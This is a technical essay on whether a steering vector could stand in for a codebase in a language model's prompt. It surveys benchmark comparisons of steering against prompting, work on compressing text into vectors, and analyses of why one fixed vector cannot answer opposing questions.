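A codebase vector is only worth building if a prompt can't do the same job efficiently enough. Goedecke thinks prompting works better for most of the things people might use steering for. For example, someone who wants a longer answer can ask for one instead of using a verbosity vector. Prompt tokens also change a model's activations, and rewording a prompt gives finer control over them than adding a vector does.

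Prompting with the codebase requires no careful wording. The 100,000 tokens go straight into the context window, with no extraction, no training and no α to tune. Any replacement for those tokens has to work better than this, or nearly as well with much less compute.

### What a prompt does to the activations

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as a kind of steering and measure it. They take a response that a model wrote under some instruction, for example to be sycophantic, and run the same response through the model with and without the instruction. For each token i of the response, they subtract one activation from the other:

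Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

For one fixed αv to reproduce the effect of the prompt exactly, all the Δᵢ would need the same direction and length. But their lengths vary widely. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sycophancy instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others, and other instructions and models showed the same pattern.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength vary from token to token:

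h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training fits v, w and b so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. The direction is still fixed, but the edit now depends on the activation it changes.

Even this was not flexible enough for every short instruction. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a script can check, the best version for Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of formatting instructions, compared with 85.7% when the instruction was in the prompt. Five of the twelve types of instruction include a detail, such as how many sections to write, and one vector per type cannot convey whether the answer should have two sections or three. Without those five types, a version that steers at every layer beat prompting on three of the four models, up from one with all twelve types. So the vector could often convey the type of instruction but not the detail in it, which is discouraging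 if you want a vector to carry the arguments of `close_invoice`.

### AxBench

Much of the evidence that prompting beats steering comes from *AxBench* (2025). *AxBench* steers two Google chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. Each of the four model-and-layer combinations has its own list of 500 concepts drawn from sparse autoencoder features. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees". The model has to carry out an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, and work the concept into its answer.

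For each concept, the methods that need data get 72 responses that contain the concept and 72 that don't. The test then uses ten new instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the score. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rates every response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it addresses the instruction, and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

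score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but any zero rating makes the whole score zero. A vector that makes the model write about apple trees without writing the poem therefore scores zero.

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a short prompt telling the model to bring in the concept, and that prompt is placed before the instruction. Averaged over the four lists, prompting scored highest at 0.894, followed by LoReFT at 0.741. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the weights frozen and trains a small edit to the activations, which varies with the activation. Full fine-tuning has a score only for the 2-billion-parameter model, where its 0.676 was not far behind prompting's average of 0.715. The best fitted vector averaged 0.543. An extracted vector, made by essentially the subtraction recipe that Goedecke sketched, averaged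 0.239.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, say the prompt baseline can seem unfair because the models' developers trained them to follow instructions. They also argue that *AxBench* underestimated how well sparse autoencoders can steer. When they used labelled data to choose which features to boost, steering with those features worked almost as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting.

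*AxBench* concepts take only a few words to describe, so the benchmark compares prompting with steering where prompts can be shortest. An engineer with a codebase has reason to care about this, but not about whether prompting had an unfair advantage. Like the steering studies on code, the benchmark also tests only what the models already know.

### Have trained vectors caught up?

Extracted vectors have stayed far behind prompting, but fitted ones have improved a lot since *AxBench* appeared. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed the training goal. Their method raises the probability of a response with the concept relative to a response to the same instruction without it. In May 2026, Bao and colleagues went further by adding the vector at just four tokens of the prompt and nowhere in the answer. Later tokens feel the effect mainly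 through the KV cache. Heyman and Vandeputte tested their method on *AxBench* too, along with a version that adds a fixed vector at every layer. All the figures in this table are *AxBench* scores, from 0 to 2:

| Model | Steering method | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Extracted vector, one layer | 0.322 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fitted vector, new training goal (2025) | 0.892 | 1.075 |
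| Gemma-2-9B | Fitted vector on four prompt tokens (2026) | 0.905 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fixed vector at every layer, trained to imitate a prompt (2026) | 1.053 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B | The same, with strength varying by token (2026) | 1.120 | 1.075 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fitted vector on four prompt tokens (2026) | 1.102 | 1.060 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Fitted vector, new training goal (2025) | 1.230 | 1.486 |
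| Gemma-3-27B | Fitted vector, new training goal (2025) | 1.269 | 1.547 |

On Gemma-2-9B, the gap has closed. The fixed vector at every layer came within 0.03 of prompting. It interests me most because it has the form Goedecke's "very large steering vector" would need. The activations it produced were also close to the prompted ones, even though it adds the same thing at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect to the right places.

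The two Gemma-3 models still did much better with a prompt. Those results come from a 2025 method that steers at one layer, so newer methods might do better. The Qwen result also suggests that size alone isn't the obstacle. Fine-tuning also no longer clearly beats fitted vectors on this task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that a trained shift in Gemma-2-2B's activations steers about as well as a rank-8 LoRA across the 500 concepts.

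But *AxBench* scores don't measure most of the damage steering might do. Bao and colleagues tested steered models on a small set of school maths problems, with an average prompt of about 1,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97.0% of them without steering, 93.4% with a prompt asking it to include some concept, 79.2% with the four-token vector, and 6.9% with a vector on every token. In all three models they tested, prompting was also the best method overall for getting the concept into these answers.

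This is a serious concern for a codebase vector, which would have to stay on while the model reasons step by step about code. The comparison is imperfect, because forcing apple trees into a maths answer is a distraction, while knowledge of the code would be relevant to the task. Still, the prompt introduced the same distraction and did far less damage.

The broadest comparison is Yang, Jiang and colleagues' *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma-2 models. They measured how strongly each method expressed a concept and how it affected general knowledge, maths, reading, safety, bias and more. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of their two prompting baselines without causing more side effects overall.

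Heyman and Vandeputte's method had the strongest effect. Across 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept rating by 1.31 points and lowered the rating for addressing the instruction by 0.48. Prompting raised the first by 0.96 and lowered the second by only 0.11. An extracted vector did worse than prompting on both, raising the first by 0.31 and lowering the second by 0.27. Heyman and Vandeputte's method is a reasonable choice if only the concept matters, but for work on a billing system, it matters more that the model answers the question.

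### Giving the model the code

To prompt a model about a codebase, you can supply all of the source, retrieve the parts that look relevant, or write a summary of it.

If the code fits in the context window, supplying all of it is the most complete option. It is also the only one that doesn't require guessing beforehand which lines will matter. Many company codebases are far larger than 100,000 tokens, though, which leaves the other two options.

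Retrieval looks up files, functions or documentation for each request and puts only those in the prompt. A coding agent, a model that can run commands and open files, does something similar when it searches the repository. Retrieval works well for single facts. For example, a search for `close_invoice` finds `ledger/settle.py`, and the model reads the function's arguments from that file.

Relations between parts of the code are harder to find by searching. The same search finds every place that calls the function by name, but it could miss the nightly job that relies on the error to stop, if that job only checks whether another script failed. An agent can find the job through several searches, but only if it suspects that something depends on the error indirectly. Someone who knows the codebase would remember the job. That familiarity is what makes a vector or a fine-tune tempting, though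 it also seems to be the kind of knowledge a vector is least likely to hold.

### Written summaries of a repository

The usual written summary is a context file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which agents load at the start of a session. Model and agent developers recommend these files, which typically describe how the project works, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. They are the closest thing in everyday use to what Goedecke wants from a vector, a compact substitute for having read the code.

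*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested whether AGENTS.md files help several coding agents on SWE-bench, a well-known set of real repository tasks, and on a second benchmark, CTXBench. The files did not significantly improve the agents' performance, although the agents followed the instructions in them and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result.

A likely explanation is that the agents could already read the repository, so an overview told them little they couldn't find out themselves. SWE-bench also uses popular open-source projects, which the models had probably seen in training. An overview would tell a model more if the codebase were private or the model had no access to the files.

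How the agent gets the text may also matter. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) separates the method of delivery from the content by comparing ways of supplying the context, including loading the whole file every time and giving the agent a hint about which wiki pages to look up. It also distinguishes such files, which are written in advance, from retrieval that searches the code for each request.

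Given the null result, a vector that captured only the gist of a repository would probably do no better than a written summary. Goedecke's proposal would therefore be worth the trouble only if the vector carried details that a summary leaves out.

### Skills, and when to write them

More specific notes do better. A "skill" is a short written guide to a particular kind of task, often with helper scripts. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures whether skills help agents, using tasks that a program can check. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, describes an earlier version of the benchmark with 86 tasks in 11 fields, from healthcare to software engineering, and 7,308 runs. Agents attempted the tasks without skills, with skills people had curated, or with skills the model had written for itself.

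In the latest version, which has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of agent and model, curated skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across combinations. Short guides to a procedure worked better than exhaustive documentation, and skills could partly make up for using a smaller model.

The skills the models wrote for themselves did not help, and in the earlier version they lowered success by 1.3 points on average. Curated skills also lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points, which *SoK* attributes to guidance that conflicted with what the model already did well.

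In *LLM-generated skills work, if you generate them afterwards*, Goedecke objects that the experiment's prompt told the model to write its skill documents before attempting the task. He argues that the model can then only write down what it already knows from training, and that current reasoning models plan before they start anyway. He would ask for the skill after the model has solved the problem, when it has learned something worth recording.

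His example happens to be about steering. He had OpenAI's coding agent Codex help him boost features in an 8-billion-parameter model until it kept talking about going to the movies. This took a while because Codex had to learn that the final layer is too late to extract useful features, that the middle layers work, and that about 10,000 activations is a hundred times too few to train a sparse autoencoder. He then had Codex write up the process as a skill. A fresh Codex session with that skill got the method working on another 8-billion-parameter model right away.

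This is one anecdote with no control, though the reasoning behind it is convincing. It also suggests a simple alternative to the codebase vector. After an agent has spent an hour working out why the nightly job stops, it can write a two-sentence explanation for the next session. The note takes perhaps fifty tokens and works with any model, including those behind an API. Anyone on the team can also read and correct it, which nobody can do with the vector's 131,072 numbers.

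*SkillJuror* (2026) lists follow-ups that researchers are already testing, in which systems distil skills from repositories and documents, or from an agent's successful and failed attempts. It also mentions a new problem with large skill libraries, where agents can fail because they choose the wrong skill.

### What the prompt costs

Notes add few tokens to a prompt, but the full source adds 100,000 to every request. An agent may make 40 requests to the model during one task, which would mean sending 4 million tokens of source code.

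Caching removes much of this cost. If the start of the prompt hasn't changed, the software can reuse its KV cache, and commercial APIs generally charge less for cached tokens. The cache still takes up memory. At ordinary dimensions for an 8-billion-parameter model (keys and values of 1,024 numbers each per layer, at two bytes a number), 100,000 tokens need about 13 gigabytes. Each new token also has to attend to all of them. And when someone edits a file near the start of the prompt, the software has to recompute the cache for everything after the edit. (Researchers have also trained much smaller caches to replace a long prompt.)

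Long prompts can also reduce accuracy, because models tend to miss details more often when the relevant lines are surrounded by a lot of irrelevant text. So the model might give a better answer about `close_invoice` with just `ledger/settle.py` in the prompt than with the whole codebase. This is a good argument for retrieval but a weak one for a steering vector, which would mix in the irrelevant code too.

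A steering vector would add very little computation at inference, only one addition per token at each steered layer, and would take up no space in the context window. This is its main advantage over a prompt, and it grows with the number of requests. But the vector would go out of date as soon as the code changed, and someone would have to extract or fit it again, whereas a prompt would include the change the next time anyone sent it.

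### What steering adds to a prompt

Commenters on Goedecke's post, including antirez, pointed out that steering can change some trained-in behaviour that prompting can't. A vector can also be harder to override than a prompt. Wu and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B to keep certain things out of its answers, then had the user's message argue against the rule. A vector fitted to suppress the same content scored 0.734, while the better of two ways of placing the rule in the prompt scored 0.275. In their main suppression test, which had no such attacks, the prompt did better than the vector.

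Steering and prompting also work well together. Heyman and Vandeputte raised Gemma-2-9B's score on the IFEval formatting instructions from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1% by adding a steering vector, and its answers stayed almost as coherent.

These advantages have little to do with facts about a codebase, since the 8-billion-parameter model doesn't reject the code it is given and no user is disputing what `close_invoice` returns. Combining a vector with retrieval might still be useful. The vector could keep the model to the house style through a long session, to the extent that the model already knows that style, while retrieval supplies the facts.

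In May 2026, Goedecke thought that if steering had practical uses, they should become apparent within six months. DwarfStar 4 gave him little evidence of them at first. He called its steering "very rudimentary" and noted that a prompt could reproduce its verbosity example. Within days of DwarfStar 4's release, antirez reported that steering let him use the model with more freedom.

At that point, antirez's plans for the project were benchmarks, a coding agent, more ports and running the model across several machines, but not the library of ready-made features that Goedecke had wondered about. For specialised knowledge, he imagined separate versions of the model, such as one for coding and one for law, which means changing the weights. The user would load a version depending on the question.

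In 2026 research, fitted steering vectors caught up with prompts on some models at inserting a familiar concept into an answer. Nobody seems to have published an attempt during those six months to encode a codebase in one.

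## How much text a vector can store, and whether the model can use it

But researchers have stored other kinds of text in vectors and measured how much fits. Their results test the simplest reading of Goedecke's guess, that a codebase contains too much information for a vector to hold.

The most striking measurements come from Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. Their method, now known as cramming, fits one vector to one text:

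1. Put an extra vector in front of the text, where the embedding of a first token would go. It starts out random.
2. Run the frozen model over the vector and the text, and measure the probability it gives each token, given the vector and all the tokens before it.
3. Adjust the vector by gradient descent to raise those probabilities.
4. Repeat up to 5,000 times, or until the model's first choice is right at every token.

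To get the text back, you give the model only the vector and have it generate text. Fitting one vector took from a dozen seconds to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much could fit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each holds at most d·b bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size |V| takes at most log₂|V| bits. The number of tokens L that the vector can specify is then

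L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

Llama-3.1-8B has the same width (d = 4,096) and number of layers as the example model here, and its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, a vector holds at most 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from the vocabulary takes about 16.97 bits, so the limit is 65,536 / 16.97, or about 3,860 tokens.

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B recovered passages of up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, with at least 99% of the tokens right. The maximum was the same for old books, which the model may have seen in training, and for fan fiction published after October 2024, so memorisation of the books doesn't explain the result. Smaller models recovered shorter passages, up to 512 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and 80 for Pythia-160M.

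*Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) reports a similar experiment with shorter texts. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 passages in the paper's three main test sets. The set with the longest passages averaged 237 tokens per passage.

### Why surprise matters more than length

A vector that can hold 1,568 tokens of a novel can hold only 792 tokens of random words, because it only has to supply what the model can't predict, and the model can predict more of the novel. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, that token carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10.

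Kuratov and colleagues therefore add up the surprise of all the tokens, first without the vector and then with it:

information gain = H(text) − H(text given the vector)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was about 4,866 bits on books, 4,769 on fan fiction and 4,541 on random words. These are nearly the same, although the number of tokens differs by a factor of two. If a text's total surprise was below the model's limit, the text came back intact. If it was above, the vector removed a roughly constant number of bits and left the rest. (Their results table gives no unit, but they define the gain in bits, and a later study that states its results in bits found almost the same gain per token.)

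That later study, *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), also measured how many training steps it took to add each token to the vector. More surprising tokens usually took more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Code should suit this kind of storage fairly well. The first appearance of `close_invoice` might take 20 bits or more to store, because someone at the company made the name up. The name takes far fewer bits when it follows `from ledger.settle import`, and the brackets and indentation around it take almost none.

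### Storing the billing system

Suppose the code carries 1 bit of surprise per token on average, though the true figure depends on the model and the code. The 100,000 tokens then contain 100,000 bits, which would take 21 vectors to store at 4,866 bits per vector. If the code were as unpredictable as the books, at about 3.1 bits per token, it would take 64 vectors.

This also assumes that capacity grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Kuratov and colleagues found that it nearly does, but they only tested this on two smaller models. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector. They estimate that Llama-3.1-8B could store *The Hobbit*, which is about 120,000 tokens, in 128 vectors.

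Here is how these sizes compare, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each per layer (8 heads of 128), as assumed earlier for the KV cache:

| What is stored | Size in numbers |
|---|---|
| One input vector, or a steering vector at one layer | 4,096 |
| KV cache for one token | 65,536 |
| 21 input vectors | 86,016 |
| Steering vector with a separate part for each of 32 layers | 131,072 |
| KV cache for the whole codebase | about 6.6 billion |

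The KV cache for a single token is as large as 16 input vectors, and one input vector can hold several pages of a novel, so the cache is a very inefficient way to store text. The whole codebase takes up only about 200 kilobytes when written as token numbers at 17 bits each. The cache is much larger because it holds the results of processing the code. If the text were stored in 21 vectors, the model would still have to do all of that processing.

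Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the vector for 1,568 tokens takes up slightly more disk space than the plain text. But it takes up only one position in the context window, while the text takes up 1,568.

The largest form of the codebase vector has 131,072 numbers, more than the 21 input vectors combined. Tarasov and colleagues tested something of the same size by training a separate vector for every layer, still at a position of its own in front of the text. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced 8,192 tokens of a book perfectly, and they ran out of GPU memory before they found the limit. At about 3 bits per token, those 8,192 tokens contain roughly 25,000 bits, a quarter of what the billing system contains under the 1-bit assumption.

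A codebase vector doesn't have to store every token. Suppose an engineer mainly wants the model to know how to call 300 functions, and each signature contains 40 bits of information that the model can't already predict. The total of 12,000 bits would fit in three input vectors. Someone arguing for extraction could fairly say that familiarity with a codebase takes far less storage than the code itself.

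### From an input vector to a steering vector

All these vectors are fitted, but Goedecke proposed an extracted one. Kuratov and colleagues compare their method with encoders, usually language models trained for the purpose, that turn a text into a shorter series of vectors. These encoders rarely compress a text more than tenfold if it has to be recoverable exactly. At that rate, the billing system would need about 10,000 vectors. Subtracting and averaging activations without training would presumably do worse.

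The position of the vector matters too. A crammed vector has its own place in front of the text, so every later token can attend to it, and what the model gets out of it depends on what has come before. That is how one fixed vector can lead to 1,568 different next tokens in the right order. (This bears on whether a fixed vector could serve many different questions, although continuing a passage is easier than answering an arbitrary question about it.)

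A steering vector in the usual form h + αv has no token position of its own and is added to each token's residual stream, which also carries the question. Bao and colleagues' four-token vector is somewhere between having its own positions and sharing the question's.

People have tried to store text in an added vector, but the texts were much shorter than a codebase. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes fitting one vector per sentence and adding it to the activations of a frozen GPT-2, whose residual stream is only 768 numbers wide. The experiments varied the layer and the tokens where the vector was added, because the layer affects how well the model can recover the sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) returns to this approach and defines a steering vector for a text as one that makes the model write exactly that text when injected.

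Another reason to expect less from a vector added in the middle of the model is that fewer layers are left to extract the text from it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to a few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and measured how much text they could recover from one input vector. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 97 tokens with only its first layer, 184 with its first two and 400 with its first four, compared with 1,438 for the full model. With only its last four layers, it recovered 330. The model evidently recovers more text with more layers, and a vector added at layer 16 of 32 would pass through only half of them. Nobody seems to have measured the capacity of such a vector on a model this size, but I would guess it is well below 4,866 bits.

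### Getting the text back exactly

The 99% accuracy threshold in the original experiments can overstate how much text the model reproduces when it writes freely. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by teacher forcing, which means the model always sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, even if it got them wrong itself. Tarasov and colleagues found that the remaining errors fell mostly on the first two tokens of the passage, and that after a wrong start the model wrote something else entirely. For Llama-3.1-8B, vectors with over 99% accuracy under teacher forcing reproduced on average between 0.4% and 40% of the text in free generation, depending on the set of runs.

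Their own method trains the vector until the model gets the first token right, then adds the second token and continues training the same vector, and so on. It stops when the model can no longer get every token right within a fixed number of training steps. On 50 book passages, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, with an information gain of 4,391 bits.

Even these vectors reproduced only about 70% of the text in free generation. Training had stopped as soon as the right token scored slightly higher than any other, so small rounding differences between the training run and step-by-step generation could change which token ranked first. When Tarasov and colleagues required a clear lead and trained harder on the tokens that lacked one, recovery rose to 100%, but the average length fell to 700 tokens. By that stricter standard, the billing system would need roughly twice as many vectors.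 Running the model the same way for generation as for training also recovered most of the lost text, without reducing capacity.

An approximate copy is a bigger problem for code than for prose. A summary of a novel can still be useful with a wrong word in it, but a call to `close_invoice` with its two arguments swapped will either fail or, worse, run with the wrong values.

### A model that can recite but not use the text

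Suppose the model can use the 21 vectors to reproduce the code perfectly, and you ask which arguments `close_invoice` takes. The definition is 60,000 tokens into the code. The vectors were trained only to make the model reproduce the code from the beginning, so the reliable way to reach the definition is to write out the 60,000 tokens before it. Those tokens would take up the context window that Goedecke wanted to free. You could fit separate vectors to each file and unpack only `ledger/settle.py`, but whatever chose the right file could open it directly instead.

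The vectors would be far more useful if the model could answer questions from them directly. Sastre and Rosá tried to use their stored texts for something other than reconstruction, but could not without further training. They still think a model should be able to answer questions from such a vector, but suspect it would need fine-tuning first.

Tarasov and colleagues tested this more systematically on two multiple-choice benchmarks where guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. For each item, they fitted a vector to the text that comes before the answer and put it in front of that same text, so the model had its usual input plus a vector from which it could reproduce that input.

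| Model | Benchmark | Text only | With a vector fitted token by token | With a vector fitted all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | HellaSwag | 61.9% | 40.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 63.5% | 43.3% | 47.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | HellaSwag | 53.6% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | ARC-Easy | 67.3% | 56.0% | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | HellaSwag | 44.0% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | ARC-Easy | 53.1% | 49.1% | 50.5% |

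The results with a vector include only items whose text the model could reproduce perfectly under teacher forcing, so failed storage can't explain the drop. The drop was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which can store the most text.

A codebase vector would replace the text, and Tarasov and colleagues also tested this on SmolLM2-1.7B. The model could recite the question from the vector but mostly couldn't answer it. With the vector alone, accuracy was 34.6% on HellaSwag and 30.9% on ARC-Easy. On the harder ARC-Challenge it was 22.9%, which is no better than guessing.

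The results were even worse when the model had to write its answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B normally scored 63.2% with five worked examples in the prompt. When one vector replaced both the examples and the question, it scored zero, and none of its answers were in a usable form. When the vector replaced only the examples and the question stayed as text, it scored 48.1%. A codebase vector would be used this second way, with the background in the vector and the question in the prompt. However, the knowledge MMLU tests is already in the model's weights, so this result mostly measures how much the vector interferes. A random vector in the same place lowered the score only slightly, to 62.7%.

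To find out where the damage happens, Tarasov and colleagues stopped the other tokens from attending to the vector at chosen layers. Blocking attention in just the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. Blocking it in the late layers, where tokens attended to the vector most, had little effect on either until the block extended to the early layers. Attention to the vector in the early layers therefore both retrieves the text and disrupts the model's other work, which suggests that you can't easily keep one effect and remove the other.

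The vectors don't look much like representations of meaning. Kuratov and colleagues fitted several vectors to the same passage from different random starts, and found them scattered about as widely as vectors for different passages. Points on the line between two of them did not reproduce the passage perfectly. So you probably couldn't combine two files by adding their vectors, or adjust a vector slightly after a small edit to the code. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming can work by "brittle steering", which pushes the model through one sequence of tokens without giving it information it can use in other ways.

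### Which version of "too much information" survives

The simple version of the objection holds for a single vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer. Such a vector stores about 5,000 bits, even in the favourable position in front of the text, so it could hold perhaps a twentieth of the billing system, or the signatures of about 120 functions.

The objection is much weaker for the "very large" vector that Goedecke had in mind. A vector for every layer has stored at least 25,000 bits, and a few dozen input vectors could probably store the whole codebase. Neither is the usual kind of steering vector, but both are tiny compared with a full fine-tune, and neither changes the model's weights. The amount of information in a codebase therefore doesn't show that the weights have to change.

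Still, nobody has shown how to store that much text in a vector in a form the model can also use. The cramming results don't prove that this is impossible, because those vectors were trained only to reproduce text. A vector trained on questions and answers about the code might store fewer bits, but in a more useful form.

The goal a vector is fitted to may affect whether the model can use the stored text. For some vectors, Tarasov and colleagues added the goal of keeping the model's activations close to those it has when it reads the text normally. They then had SmolLM2-1.7B continue past the end of 16 stored passages. Another model judged 12 of the continuations relevant, compared with 10 for ordinary crammed vectors, and SmolLM2 reproduced the passages equally well with both kinds. With so few passages, the difference could easily be chance. They describe combining perfect recall with usable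 meaning in one vector as the central open problem.

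## Whether one fixed vector can serve many different questions

Suppose a refactor of the billing system has swapped the names of two functions, so that `void_invoice` now marks an invoice as paid and `close_invoice` cancels it. A model that hasn't seen the code can only guess from the names. It wrongly picks `close_invoice` when you ask which function marks an invoice as paid, and wrongly picks `void_invoice` when you ask which one cancels an invoice.

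A language model chooses its next token by giving every candidate a score. Treat each name as one token, and say that the wrong name leads by 2 points on both questions. Now add a steering vector that raises the score of one name by v_close and the other by v_void, whatever the question. To correct both answers, it has to satisfy

v_void − v_close > 2 (which function marks an invoice as paid?)

v_close − v_void > 2 (which function cancels an invoice?)

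Adding the two lines gives 0 > 4, so no such vector exists. A longer or more precise vector wouldn't help, because the two questions need opposite changes and the vector makes the same change to both.

The same problem arises without a misleading guess from the model. With private code, the model may well start out neutral between the two names. The vector would then need v_void > v_close for one question and v_close > v_void for the other, which is impossible. With 300 function names to choose from, the vector would make the same name the most likely answer to every question.

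All this assumes that the vector changes the scores by the same amounts for every question. That holds at the very end of the model, where a matrix U turns the last layer's activation into scores:

U(h + αv) = Uh + αUv

The second term doesn't contain h, so it can't depend on the question. (Most models rescale the activation just before this step, but that multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so it can't change which name scores highest.) A vector added at an earlier layer, however, passes through the later layers, which are not linear.

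### How later layers can tell the questions apart

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give a construction that shows how a fixed shift can escape the contradiction. Suppose an activation is the sum of two parts, one for the task and one for the current token. The next feed-forward block has one hidden unit for every possible pair of task and token. Each unit counts how many of its two parts are present, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive:

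unit = max(0, matches − 1)

The unit outputs 1 if both parts are present and 0 otherwise. The unit that outputs 1 then adds its own stored answer to the residual stream.

For the swapped functions, the steering vector can supply the task part, roughly "this is the billing system", and the question can supply the other part. One unit fires for "billing system" and "mark as paid" and holds the answer `void_invoice`, while a different unit fires for "billing system" and "cancel" and holds `close_invoice`. Both questions therefore get the right answer with the same vector.

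But in this construction, the block's weights already contain the answers. Answering questions about 300 facts from the billing system needs 300 units that already hold those facts, and the 8-billion-parameter model doesn't have them because it finished training before the company wrote the code. The vector points to something the model already has, like the function pointer of Todd and colleagues, and here the mechanism is explicit. This may also be how a fixed shift can reproduce gains from reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues prove only that such a block can exist and don't claim that training produces it. Later layers may also have other ways to make the effect of a fixed shift depend on the question.

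### A context as a change to the weights

What does reading the code do to the model's computation, then, if not add a fixed vector? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact answer for a single block. Take one token of a question. Call the attention output at that token a when the code is missing and a + δ when it is there. The feed-forward block starts by multiplying this output by a weight matrix W. To get the same result without the code, you can leave a alone and change W by

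ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). ΔW is the smallest change to W that achieves this, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It is a rank-one matrix, a single column times a single row, and has no effect on inputs at right angles to a.

So at one block and one token, a rank-one change to one matrix can replace all 100,000 tokens of code. But δ and a are specific to that token, and the next token or question needs a different change. The model doesn't make these changes when it runs. Dherin and colleagues show only that making them would give the same output as putting the code in the prompt, and finding δ requires running the model with the code in the prompt.

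This simple version leaves out the step where the block adds the attention output to the residual stream. With that step included, the context amounts to a matrix change plus an added vector, which the paper compares to steering vectors. Both the matrix change and the added vector still vary with the token.

A simplified kind of attention shows what a fixed store would need to look like. In linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes the attention weights sum to 1, every token y of the code contributes its value v_y multiplied by the match between its key k_y and the question's query q. The effect of the whole codebase is therefore

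δ = Σ (k_y · q) v_y = (Σ v_y k_yᵀ) q

The bracket on the right contains only the code, so it is one fixed matrix that exactly replaces the code for every question. A fixed vector could do the same only if every question had the same q. Ordinary models don't use linear attention. Even in a model that did, at the dimensions assumed earlier for the KV cache, each attention head would have to fit 100,000 keys into a 128-dimensional space, where they would interfere badly with one another.

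### The best fixed vector and the best fixed matrix

For ordinary models, you can ask which single change comes closest to all the token-by-token ones. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, solve this for a vector and for a matrix. Suppose you have recorded n pairs of a_i and δ_i, from different tokens and prompts. The best fixed vector is the mean of the δ_i, (1/n) Σ δ_i, as in the subtraction recipe. The best fixed matrix M is the one that minimises Σ ‖M a_i − W δ_i‖², which is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

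M = (Σ W δ_i a_iᵀ)(Σ a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹

They call the two results a thought vector and a thought matrix.

In the simplest case of the swapped functions, the code shifts the activation by some u on one question and by −u on the other. The mean of the two shifts is zero, so the subtraction recipe returns a vector that does nothing. The matrix has to send a₁ to Wu and a₂ to −Wu, which it can do exactly if a₁ and a₂ lie along different lines. With activations 4,096 numbers wide, a matrix can do this for up to 4,096 questions, provided no question's activation is a combination of the others. But questions about the same codebase will probably have similar activations. Separating them takes large entries in M, which also magnify the effect of small changes in wording. Mazzawi and colleagues penalize large entries for this reason.

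They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. For each example, they run the original model with an instruction and the patched model without it. At every layer, they take the difference between the two attention outputs, update the vector and the matrix to reduce it, and move on to the next batch. The table compares the original model, which had the instruction or dictionary in its prompt, with the patched model, which didn't:

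| Task | Original model, with prompt | Patched model, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a word from French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a word from Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a word in an invented dictionary of 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| The same, 16 entries | 100% | 98% |
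| The same, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The result with invented dictionaries is the most relevant so far for a private codebase, because the model can't have known the entries beforehand. The entries had been removed from the prompt at test time, and the model still retrieved 91% of them from the patch.

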